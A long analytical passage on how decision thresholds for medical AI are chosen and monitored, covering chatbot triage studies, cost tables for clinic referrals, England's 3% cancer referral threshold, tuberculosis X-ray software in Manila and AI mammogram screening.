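| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The table shows that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies and told 65% of the people who could safely stay at home to see a doctor. A threshold that was too high could explain the first error but not the second, because it would have kept more people at home.

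One possible explanation is that the chatbot rates urgency too close to the middle of the scale. Suppose a model scores urgency from 0 to 100 and recommends emergency care at 75 or above and home care below 25. If it pulls every score halfway towards 50, a patient who should score 90 gets 70 and is not sent to emergency care, while one who should score 10 gets 30 and sees a doctor unnecessarily. Lowering both thresholds by 10 points would correct the first error but not the second. Doubling each score's distance from 50 would correct both. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that scores might be pulled towards the middle because very mild and very serious cases are under-represented in the training data, but they did not test this.

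Alternatively, ChatGPT Health may have a low threshold for sending people to any doctor and a high one for sending them to emergency care. The published counts also fit this explanation. Of the 83 responses that sent people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home, few if any sent them to the emergency department. In 61 of the 83, the vignette gave only symptoms, with no measurements. Different thresholds make sense because an unnecessary appointment does less harm than an unnecessary emergency visit, but each still has to reflect the harm of missing a case.

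The figure of 52% also comes from very few cases. The 64 emergency responses were to variations on four vignettes about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. When the researchers added textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses. One of the paper's peer reviewers noted that the 16 conditions had little effect on most advice, so the 960 responses were not all separate tests.

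In the asthma case, the patient had used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the chatbot identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. The chatbot also noted that the patient could speak in full sentences. Advising delay despite recognising the danger is consistent with a high threshold for emergency care, although the explanation does not show what probability the chatbot would have given.

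Yamin and colleagues examined this question using GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The other models in the comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. The probabilities from every model, including GPT-5-mini, separated emergencies from other cases well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the difference comes from how the models weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary emergency referrals, rather than from an inability to recognise emergencies.

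Their own results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could have been caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities. Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50% without adding unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally adds some, so the original decisions probably did not follow a consistent threshold. Yamin and colleagues could not investigate further because OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT Health's instructions and the version originally tested was no longer available. The high AUCs also depend on the same four emergency vignettes.

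OpenAI told Pulse, a news outlet for British GPs, that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model.

### One letter or a free answer

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera replied that the format of the test had caused much of the failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally ask a question. The current version of the reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), keeps the original experiment and adds a second, which gave a different result.

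In the first experiment, five other models judged 17 scenarios. They were correct 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when patients wrote ordinary messages and the models answered freely. The difference was much larger in an asthma scenario, where three models recommended emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

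The first experiment used 17 new scenarios, written by language models under a physician's direction, instead of the original vignettes. Its case of ketoacidosis was much more obvious than the one given to ChatGPT Health. The ordinary messages also differed from the exam format in several ways at once. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave six models the 60 original vignettes and varied the wording and answer format separately.

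| | Original wording, one letter | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

This time, free answers did not improve the results and had the highest rate of under-triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation generally solves the problem.

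Part of the rate reflects how two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted all the free answers, including their own, into letters. Every under-triaged free answer received the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although many had told the patient to be seen the same day, or to go to the emergency department if a blood test at home was abnormal. The scale had no level for same-day care. The study can't show how much of the difference came from scoring and how much from the advice, because the models produced new advice in each format.

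The reply leaves the result for ChatGPT Health largely unexplained, because the researchers had no access to the product. They also tested their six models only on the basic version of each vignette, without the changes in race, sex, barriers to care or added remarks. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four basic emergency vignettes, so most of its 33 errors came from variants that the researchers did not test.

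The asthma vignette without measurements was difficult in every format. The six models recommended emergency care in only 7 of 42 responses, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. The count for the six models uses the first of the two scoring models to classify free answers. But the physician who audited the answers did not agree that emergency care was the only defensible choice here. If the physician is right, some of the 52% reflects disagreement between doctors rather than a failure of the chatbot.

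These experiments also suggest that a language model may not have a single threshold. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for the same asthma patient in 4 of 25 attempts with one answer format and in all 25 with another, with nothing else changed. Yamin and colleagues inferred thresholds from yes-or-no answers, so the same models might have different thresholds in an ordinary conversation.

### When there are more than two choices

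Triage often has several levels, so a single cost ratio is not enough. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) uses a cost table for clinics in Nigeria, where staff can treat a patient, refer them to a hospital that day or refer them immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi describe the costs as illustrative. Both work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI service for such clinics.

| Correct decision | Treat at the clinic | Refer today | Refer now |
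| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat at the clinic | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

A benchmark tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits. An earlier version counted an emergency as handled safely if the model referred the patient at all. By that measure, all three models scored 100%. But Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, told 77 of the 100 patients with emergencies to go to hospital that day instead of immediately. A delay of hours can be fatal for patients with meningitis or sepsis.

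The published results are detailed enough to calculate a range for the total cost of each model's decisions, but not an exact figure, because they do not show whether patients who should have stayed at the clinic received a same-day or an immediate referral.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Refer everyone now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies referred immediately, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 100 |
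| "Refer today" patients referred immediately, of 60 | 51 | 34 | 0 | 60 |
| "Refer today" patients kept at the clinic, of 60 | 4 | 21 | 29 | 0 |
| "Treat at the clinic" patients referred, of 40 | 19 | 9 | 2 | 40 |
| Total cost | 141–179 | 182–200 | 763–767 | 240 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest cost with these weights, although Llama 3.3 70B makes the most correct decisions (136 compared with 126). Gabriel and Olawuyi report that Llama has the lowest cost, at 1.86 per patient compared with 1.91 for Claude, but their own table and counts give at most 1.00 for Llama and 0.90 for Claude.

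They also tried two other sets of costs. When the cost of a missed emergency was extremely high and the cost of an unnecessary referral was low, referring everyone immediately did better than any of the models. When the cost of an unnecessary referral was high because hospitals were nearly full, Llama 3.1 8B did best, even though it downgraded 77 emergencies. A health service that finds this unacceptable should reconsider the costs before it chooses a model.

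### Asking about missing warning signs

Weighing the harm of a missed emergency more accurately doesn't help if the chatbot lacks the fact that would reveal the danger. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain reached its peak within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask, and recommends a routine appointment.

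Clinicians often respond to doubt by asking another question, which can be better than lowering the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people report only a headache to a chatbot, and 20 of them have a bleed. If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, the threshold for sending someone there is a 5% risk of a bleed. The chatbot asks how quickly the pain peaked, and 16 of the 20 people with a bleed and 49 of the other 980 say "within seconds". The risk is about 25% for the people who give that answer and about 0.4% for everyone else.

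| | No question, 5% threshold | No question, 2% threshold | One question, 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeds missed | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Unnecessary trips | 0 | 980 | 49 |
| Total harm | 380 | 980 | 125 |

If the chatbot doesn't ask the question, it has to treat everyone as having the same 2% risk, so it can only send everybody to the emergency department or nobody. Sivanathan and colleagues similarly warn that referring everyone in response to uncertainty is not safe triage either, because it crowds emergency departments and leads to needless tests.

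They argue that current models rarely recognise when they need more information. In one study they review, researchers simulated 1,000 consultations about headaches and removed details from the patients' accounts. When only 20% of the information remained, the models recognised in 13.8% of cases that they could not yet decide, up from 5.2% with complete information. The models also did not consider a wider range of diagnoses.

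Fraile Navarro and colleagues found more caution in the free-text answers of their six models. In about 60% of the answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient. These figures come from a search for key phrases, and an answer that included a question may not have included the most important one. Still, they show that a single-message test can score a chatbot's opening question as if it were its final advice.

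Asking more questions does not always improve a chatbot's diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. In another, with 13,917 people, chatbots that conducted a structured interview before suggesting a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead the conversation.

A model also has to use the answers. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models conversations between nurses and emergency patients, a few turns at a time. The models picked out relevant facts from the later turns, but they assigned less probability to the correct urgency level as the conversation went on. Their predictions clustered around the middle levels, as ChatGPT Health's did. The nurses had already asked good questions, so better ones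 would not have helped much here.

A chatbot's stated confidence also does not reliably identify the dangerous cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on messages written to contain all the facts needed to choose the right level of care. The chatbots still under-triaged 23 emergencies. They rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of them. Across all responses that included a confidence rating, 95.6% were rated high.

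Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the chatbot can question a patient with scripted answers before it gives advice. They consider this the most important experiment missing from research on chatbot triage.

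## Who should set the threshold, and how?

Someone has to decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm before a model can apply that weighting, and they can't work it out from patient data. Two doctors can agree on how many more cancers a lower threshold would find and how many false alarms it would add, and still disagree about whether to lower it because one is more concerned about unnecessary biopsies. Every threshold therefore involves a value judgement, even when a hospital keeps the software's default.

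### Who could decide

Software often comes with a recommended threshold, so developers set it when nobody else does. They know how their model's scores behave, but much less about how common the disease is at a particular hospital, how long its waiting lists are or what its patients fear.

Regulators can keep a dangerous threshold off the market, but they too must decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, infer this number from how radiologists behave. They rely on an earlier estimate that American radiologists reading mammograms work at a point on their ROC curve where finding one more cancer would mean about 162 more false recalls. If that is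 the best point, finding one cancer must be worth 162 false recalls, which implies a threshold of about a 0.6% probability of cancer.

The estimate assumes that radiologists already make the right trade-off, so it can't show that they do. Their behaviour may reflect a fear of lawsuits as well as the interests of the women they screen. Fan and colleagues don't apply the figure to Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women and two usually read each mammogram.

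A guideline body can weigh the trade-offs in public and set one threshold for a whole country, although two such bodies may set different ones. Wynants and colleagues describe how American cardiology guidelines lowered the thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and a US government-backed task force later raised them. A hospital can take into account its own patients and how many scans it can do, while a clinician can consider the individual patient. But the studies of English GPs found that readiness to refer is partly a personal trait, so a patient's chance of referral can depend on which doctor is available.

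Patients live with the consequences of the threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to differ on how bad an outcome is, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more.

### Asking the patient

Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, describes a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine* in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors make the fullest case for letting patients' values set the threshold. One woman would rather risk an operation on a benign tumour than risk leaving a cancer in place, while another would not. Creel and her co-authors argue that a programmer who builds in one threshold for everybody replaces both women's judgements about their own bodies with his. They conclude that software should either show the clinician the probability of disease or combine it with the patient's values to produce a personal recommendation.

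They suggest collecting those values with a questionnaire, like the ones financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will accept. Suppose one woman's answers imply that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and another's imply 9 times. Their thresholds for a biopsy are then 2% and 10%. If both have a 4% risk, a biopsy is right only for the first woman, but a built-in threshold of 5% would send both home.

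This works badly when the patient can't be asked. A patient with sepsis may be confused or unconscious, and Wynants and colleagues point out that emergency medicine leaves little room for deliberation. Creel and her co-authors accept that software needs a sensible default for patients who have no preference or don't want to give one. Nearly every decision in an emergency department would use that default, so it matters who chooses it. A hospital could still ask sepsis survivors, and the families of people who died of it, how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case.

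In breast screening, by contrast, a radiologist may read a mammogram quickly and without meeting the woman, but the woman could have filled in a questionnaire weeks earlier. If there is too little time to ask patients when the decision is made, that is a reason to ask them beforehand, where possible.

Relying on patients' values has other difficulties. Answers can depend on how the question is asked, as they did for the students who considered when to isolate a possible COVID-19 patient. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis. And a patient who asks for a scan at a very low risk is weighing the harm to herself, but her scan also lengthens the queue for other people. Patients' values are a strong reason to let someone depart from a threshold, but somebody still has to set one for everyone.

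### England's 3% threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set such a threshold openly in its 2015 guideline on suspected cancer. The previous guideline, from 2005, had used different levels of risk for different symptoms, few of them below 5%. The group writing the new guideline looked for a lower figure to improve diagnosis. After considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of investigating more people, it agreed on 3% for urgent referrals and urgent tests such as brain scans and endoscopy.

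Pulse reported the draft as a cut from 5% to 3%. By the threshold formula, that means accepting 32 unnecessary investigations instead of 19 for each cancer among patients at the threshold. NICE does not appear to have started from such a ratio. Its *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the 3% as a consensus and the approach as pragmatic. Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for using 3% with simple combinations of symptoms when it could have used a more sophisticated assessment of risk. The criticism seems fair, but it was possible only because NICE had published the number.

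GPs apply the 3% threshold to the average risk for a patient's symptoms, sometimes taking account of age or smoking, rather than to the patient's individual risk when deciding whether to refer. The guideline uses a lower threshold for children and young people but doesn't give a figure. It doesn't apply the 3% threshold to tests that GPs can easily order, such as chest X-rays and many blood tests, which is consistent with a lower threshold for less burdensome tests.

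Patients seem to want investigation at lower risks still. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences for cancer investigation*, gave 3,469 people at 26 English general practices short descriptions of symptoms that might mean lung, pancreatic or colorectal cancer. Each description gave the risk of cancer as 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and explained the test and the likely treatment. In the first description they read, 88% chose to have the test, and participants clearly preferred testing at every level of risk. Choosing a test at a risk of 1% means accepting 99 unnecessary tests for each cancer found.

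That figure probably overstates how much testing patients would accept. There was no strong evidence that people were keener on testing when the risk was higher, although anyone weighing risk against burden should be much keener at 10% than at 1%. Colorectal cancer was the exception. Medical Xpress' *NHS cancer risk threshold 'too high' for patients, research indicates* (2014) reports that fewer people chose testing for it at low risk, probably because the test is unpleasant. People may say yes to an imaginary test, which has no waiting list, unless the description makes them think about what it involves. Banks and colleagues compared their results with the older guideline, so the gap has narrowed since.

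The guideline is still in force. NICE last reviewed it on 15 April 2026, when it changed the advice on ovarian cancer, endometrial cancer and unexplained weight loss. Nine days later, the health minister Zubir Ahmed said in a written parliamentary answer, *Bowel Cancer* (2026), that NICE had no current plans to update it further. The guideline isn't mandatory, and NICE expects doctors to consider it alongside each patient's needs, preferences and values.

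### One threshold or many?

One argument for a uniform threshold is fairness. If two people have the same risk of cancer, it is hard to justify scanning only one of them because they live in different towns. NICE noted that differences between patients could not fully explain the variation in referrals. A uniform threshold also lets auditors count the patients above it who were not referred, and it makes workload easier to predict. In a large sample of English GP records from 2016, lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would have increased the number of consultations that met it by only 8%, but lowering it to 1% would have more than doubled the number.

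However, applying the same risk threshold to everyone can require different cut-offs on a test. CA125 is a protein in the blood that is often raised in ovarian cancer. GPs in England used to order an ultrasound scan when it reached 35 units per millilitre, whatever the woman's age. NICE's January 2026 draft, *Suspected cancer*, kept 35 for women in their forties but proposed 31 for women in their fifties and 24 for those in their sixties. Ovarian cancer is more common in older women, so the same CA125 level can mean a higher risk for them. Cut-offs that vary with age can therefore treat women more equally than a single cut-off. In its replies to comments on the draft, *Suspected Cancer* (2026), NICE puts the extra cost at £2.4 million.

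For prostate cancer, the cut-offs rise with age instead, because levels of PSA, the protein the blood test measures, naturally do too. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee argues that a low fixed cut-off would find more cancers but cause unnecessary biopsies and overtreatment in some age groups. It found no strong evidence that age-specific cut-offs were better than fixed ones. It still set a cut-off for each age group, the same in every region, because practice had varied between regions.

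Thresholds that vary with patients' wishes are harder to reconcile with equal treatment. In the study by Banks and colleagues, people with higher household incomes were more likely to choose investigation for colorectal and pancreatic cancer, and people living closer to the testing centre were more likely to choose it for colorectal and lung cancer. If doctors followed these preferences, richer patients could get more tests than poorer patients at the same risk. Some of the difference may reflect the cost of a day off work rather than how much people fear cancer, and a health service could reduce that cost.

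A reasonable compromise is to set one public risk threshold for each action, let hospitals work out which score corresponds to that threshold for their own patients, and let individual patients choose a different one. This requires a model whose scores can be turned into reliable probabilities and someone to collect the local data.

### Tuberculosis software in Manila

The clearest case of setting thresholds locally is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The programs give each X-ray a score, and people who score above the threshold have a sputum test. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that the programs' accuracy varied substantially between settings even at the same threshold. WHO considers it essential to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population. According to Stop TB Partnership guidance, a score of 30 from one product doesn't mean the same as a 30 from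 another, and the meaning can differ even between two versions of one product.

The choice of threshold also depends on the purpose of testing. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* distinguishes screening the general population, where typically fewer than 5% of people have tuberculosis, from triage of people who have come to a clinic, where 10% to 20% do. People found by screening tend to have earlier disease, which looks different on an X-ray. Missing a disease in someone who came for help also raises different ethical questions from missing it in someone who did not.

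*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how one programme chose its threshold. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, ran a mobile X-ray unit in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. Before the team began using the software, radiologists sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran 641 of those earlier X-rays through the software and found that a threshold of about 27 would refer the same share. They started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

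The laboratory could handle 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the unit screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. With a threshold of 25, it referred 37.5%, and after two weeks the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, only 1.5% of samples from people who scored 28 to 31 had been positive, and the team raised the threshold again, to 32. The table shows how many tests and confirmed cases there would have been at different thresholds among people who scored at least 28.

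| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Tests saved per extra case missed, compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 10 |

The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%), and the team considered this unacceptable. By stopping at 32, the team acted as if finding a case were worth more than about 30 tests but fewer than 57, although nobody seems to have explicitly asked how many tests a case was worth. The true number of missed cases would be higher at every threshold, because most people who scored below 28 and had no symptoms never gave a sample.

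The limit on laboratory work was also partly a choice. The programme bought two more testing machines and hired technicians, and with a larger budget it could have kept a lower threshold. Carnimeo and colleagues interviewed 10 health workers and 5 officials and managers about the process, but none of the people being screened. Some staff accepted missed cases because a person whose tuberculosis got worse would probably be found later, but that person's family might disagree, since they could catch it in the meantime.

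The toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is meant to help programmes run their own calibration studies. Carnimeo and colleagues consider this the most rigorous approach but too demanding for some programmes. Their own method is quick and cheap, but it starts by copying the radiologists' referral rate, so it keeps whatever value judgement the radiologists had made.

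### A procedure

The following steps combine Wynants and colleagues' advice on choosing a range of thresholds with the local testing that WHO recommends.

1. Name the action that follows a flag, and say what happens to everyone else, because the threshold depends on both.
2. Ask patients, clinicians and whoever pays for the service how many unnecessary work-ups they would accept to find one more case. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the highest and lowest sensible numbers, which is easier than agreeing on one.
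3. Turn the answers into a range of thresholds. If people accept between 16 and 99 unnecessary work-ups, the range runs from about 6% down to 1%.
4. Run the model on recent local patients whose diagnoses are known. Count the misses and false alarms at several thresholds in the range, and compare their net benefit.
5. Repeat the count for groups whom the model might serve badly, such as older patients or those scanned on a different machine. Check that the clinic can see everyone who would be flagged.
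6. Choose a threshold. If the clinic can't cope with the number flagged, decide whether to pay for more staff or accept more misses, and say which.
7. Record the threshold, the reasons, the expected number of misses and the name of the person responsible.

The question in step 2 has to be about one *more* case, not about the average for everyone flagged.

The record in step 7 also lets other people object to the threshold. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposal for such records to come with the software, as a label that would show how the system behaves in test cases where people's values differ. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, 50 women in discussion groups said they expected clear responsibility for decisions and a way to contest them. Neither is possible if nobody knows who chose the threshold. The hospital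 can also compare later results with the record when it considers changing the threshold.

### Ruling out mammograms

Some developers and researchers want AI to screen out the least suspicious mammograms so that no radiologist reads them. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this with Mirai, a breast cancer risk model, on 114,229 mammograms from one US centre. Radiologists had already read them all, and 864 of the women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

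The action here is having a radiologist read the mammogram, which happens only if the woman scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, the AI would rule out 223 women with cancer. Radiologists had recalled 141 of them, so using the AI would miss those 141 cancers. The rest don't affect the comparison, because the radiologists had missed them too. The benefits are that radiologists would have fewer mammograms to read and some healthy women would avoid a false recall.

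| Threshold | Readings saved | Cancers lost | False recalls avoided | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 2 | 593 | 297 |
| 0.03 | 24,046 (21%) | 11 | 1,345 | 122 |
| 0.04 | 33,566 (29%) | 18 | 1,932 | 107 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 30 | 2,444 | 81 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 75 | 4,109 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 141 | 5,803 | 41 |

Suppose the people consulted by a hospital think that losing a cancer is between 50 and 200 times as bad as a false recall, a range that includes the 162 used by Fan and colleagues. If the hospital uses a value of 100, it should choose a threshold of 0.02 over 0.04. Moving from 0.02 to 0.04 loses 16 more cancers and avoids 1,339 more false recalls, which is only 84 for each cancer. The 0.04 threshold avoids 107 false recalls per cancer lost overall, but that average includes the better ratio achieved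 by the 0.02 threshold. Among the thresholds in the table, 0.04 is best if losing a cancer is between about 43 and 84 times as bad as a false recall, and 0.02 is best between about 84 and 297.

The calculation so far leaves out the readings saved, which are the main reason for using the AI. If the hospital thinks that saving 10 readings is worth as much as avoiding one false recall, the best threshold at a ratio of 162 rises from 0.02 to 0.04. At the higher threshold, 16 more women would miss an early diagnosis. Raising the threshold could still be right if the radiologists used the time to find more disease elsewhere, but the hospital should make that choice knowingly.

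The results at 0.02 also depend on only two lost cancers. With a ratio of 162, four lost cancers would make the AI worse than reading every mammogram, and a different sample of women could easily have contained four. Fan and colleagues had the same problem with another American dataset. Ruling out 19% of its mammograms avoided about 200 false recalls for each cancer lost, which is better than 162, but they could not conclude that the improvement was real. Bernstein and colleagues didn't break their results down by age or breast density, so a hospital would have to do that with its own data before choosing a threshold.

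Bernstein and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a threshold. One, the Youden index, gives 0.20, which they call mathematically optimal. At this prevalence, the index weights ruling out a woman with cancer about 131 times as heavily as having a radiologist read a healthy woman's mammogram, and few hospitals would knowingly miss a cancer to avoid 131 such readings.

Their other method is to find the highest threshold that doesn't increase the total number of missed cancers. Radiologists would have fewer mammograms to read, and a larger share of those would contain cancer, so they might find some cancers they would otherwise have missed. At a threshold of 0.05, the AI loses 30 cancers, and the mammograms that radiologists still read include 129 cancers they had missed. If they found 30% of those, they would gain about 39, more than making up for the loss. If they found 10%, they would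 gain 13, and the threshold would have to fall to 0.03. If they found 70%, it could rise to 0.09.

Nobody knows the true percentage, and Bernstein and colleagues describe all of these as hypothetical. They suggest that a regulator could require a threshold with no net increase in misses, after a study that measures how radiologists' performance changes. This rule would be clear and would not need a cost ratio, which they think is difficult to justify. It still contains a value judgement, because it treats a cancer that radiologists newly find in one woman as full compensation for a cancer that the AI rules out in another. Radiologists might also find the extra cancers by recalling more healthy women.

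On these figures, a hospital that accepts a ratio of 162 and has enough radiologists has little reason to set the threshold above 0.02, and little evidence that even 0.02 is better than having radiologists read everything. A hospital where women wait months for a result could reasonably decide differently.

### Showing the risk instead of a flag

Sometimes the software can show a patient's risk and let the patient and doctor choose the threshold. With a 6% threshold, ADNEX would flag a woman with a 7% risk of ovarian cancer and a woman with an 80% risk in the same way, although the two women and their doctors might make different choices. Wynants and colleagues recommend showing the risk when patients and doctors decide together, or when a model does not separate people with and without a condition very well. They give the example of a couple who are having trouble conceiving. An estimate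 of their chance of pregnancy helps them decide what to do, while a label of "low" or "high" hides most of the information in the estimate. Where a guideline sets a threshold, a doctor can show the patient both the threshold and their own risk and discuss the difference.

Showing clinicians the probability only helps if it is well calibrated and somebody has time to discuss it. Creel and her co-authors think it may be more honest to give a range than an exact figure when the model was trained on few patients similar to the one being assessed. A flag tied to a clear instruction is better in an emergency, and it is the only option when AI clears mammograms on its own, because no clinician sees the probability.

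A risk is more useful than a raw score. A person in Manila who is told only that her X-ray scored 33 learns nothing useful. A nurse could tell her that, in the programme's own results, 3.5% of samples from people who scored 32 to 35 were positive.

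## When should the threshold of a deployed system be changed?

A threshold should be changed when the scores no longer mean what they did when it was set, or when the harm of a miss or a false alarm has changed. These changes are hard to notice because services discover the two kinds of error at different speeds. Within days, a screening service can count the people its AI flags, but it may not learn about a missed cancer for years. Monitoring can therefore lead a service to raise its threshold when it should keep or lower it.

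### Thresholds from 2016, patients from 2023

The UK's National Health Service invites women for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each one, and a panel settles their disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Google program could replace the second reader.

The researchers began with stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, most of them taken in 2015 and 2016. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening found.

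By these figures, the AI flagged about 208 more women with cancer than the first reader did and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or about five for each extra cancer. Not all of the extra women with cancer would have been diagnosed earlier, because when the AI flagged a woman whose cancer was found between screenings, it marked the right spot in only 58% of cases.

Each service had its own threshold. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, reports that the developer used 10,000 local cases per centre to find a threshold that suited the local recall rate, and planned to do the same before any clinical use. This is more careful than using the same threshold in every hospital.

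Between November 2023 and February 2024, the AI read new mammograms from 9,266 women at two of the services, both in London. Its results did not affect anyone's care. The thresholds still came from the 2016 data. After about two weeks, the researchers found that the AI would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first readers did.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
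| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers then raised both thresholds. They wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and the panel to receive less than 2.5 times as many cases as it would with human readers alone. After the change, the AI's recall rate was exactly 2 points above the first reader's at Service 1, but still 5.3 points above at Service 2.

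The thresholds had gone wrong, but the AI could still tell breasts with cancer from those without it as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Kelly and colleagues suspect the cause was a combination of new equipment, a different mix of patients and human readers who had become more specific, especially at Service 2.

On the stored mammograms, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic machine. If a service scanned half its women on each machine, the AI would recall 8.6% overall. Raising a single threshold to bring the overall rate back to 6.3% would push the older machine's rate below 6.3%, and the service would miss cancers there that it used to catch, although nothing had changed for those women. The service would do better to raise the threshold only for the newer machine.

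In London, the old thresholds caused too many false alarms, which are easy to see. A new scanner that lowered the scores would have caused missed cases instead, and the service might have welcomed the resulting fall in the recall rate.

### Why monitoring tends to push thresholds up

Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. The recall rate is available as soon as the AI has read the images. A woman whom the AI misses gets a normal result and no further tests, unless a human reader notices something. Her cancer may then be found only when she has symptoms or returns for her next screening. The tuberculosis programme in Manila had the same problem with people who scored below its threshold.

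The two London limits cap false alarms and the panel's workload, but they do not set a minimum share of cancers that the AI must catch. Such a rule can lead to a higher threshold when the recall rate is high, but never to a lower one.

A high recall rate can mean that the threshold is too low, but recall also rises when more of the women screened have cancer, and raising the threshold is then the wrong response. Cancer was more common among the women screened after the London thresholds changed than among those screened before.

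The human readers are also an unsteady benchmark, because their recall rate depends on how many women are attending for the first time. In the stored mammograms, the AI recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, while the first reader, who had no earlier images for comparison, recalled 11.8%. The published totals imply that among women who had attended before, the AI recalled about 6.4% and the first reader about 4.5%, a gap of almost 2 points. A service could therefore go over the 2-point limit because fewer first-time attenders came that month.

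New equipment can change human readers' behaviour as well. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports that recall at first screenings in New South Wales rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000 after the switch to digital, while recall at later screenings fell from 51 to 49. The overall rate barely changed, from 58.6 to 59.8, so someone monitoring only that rate would have missed both changes.

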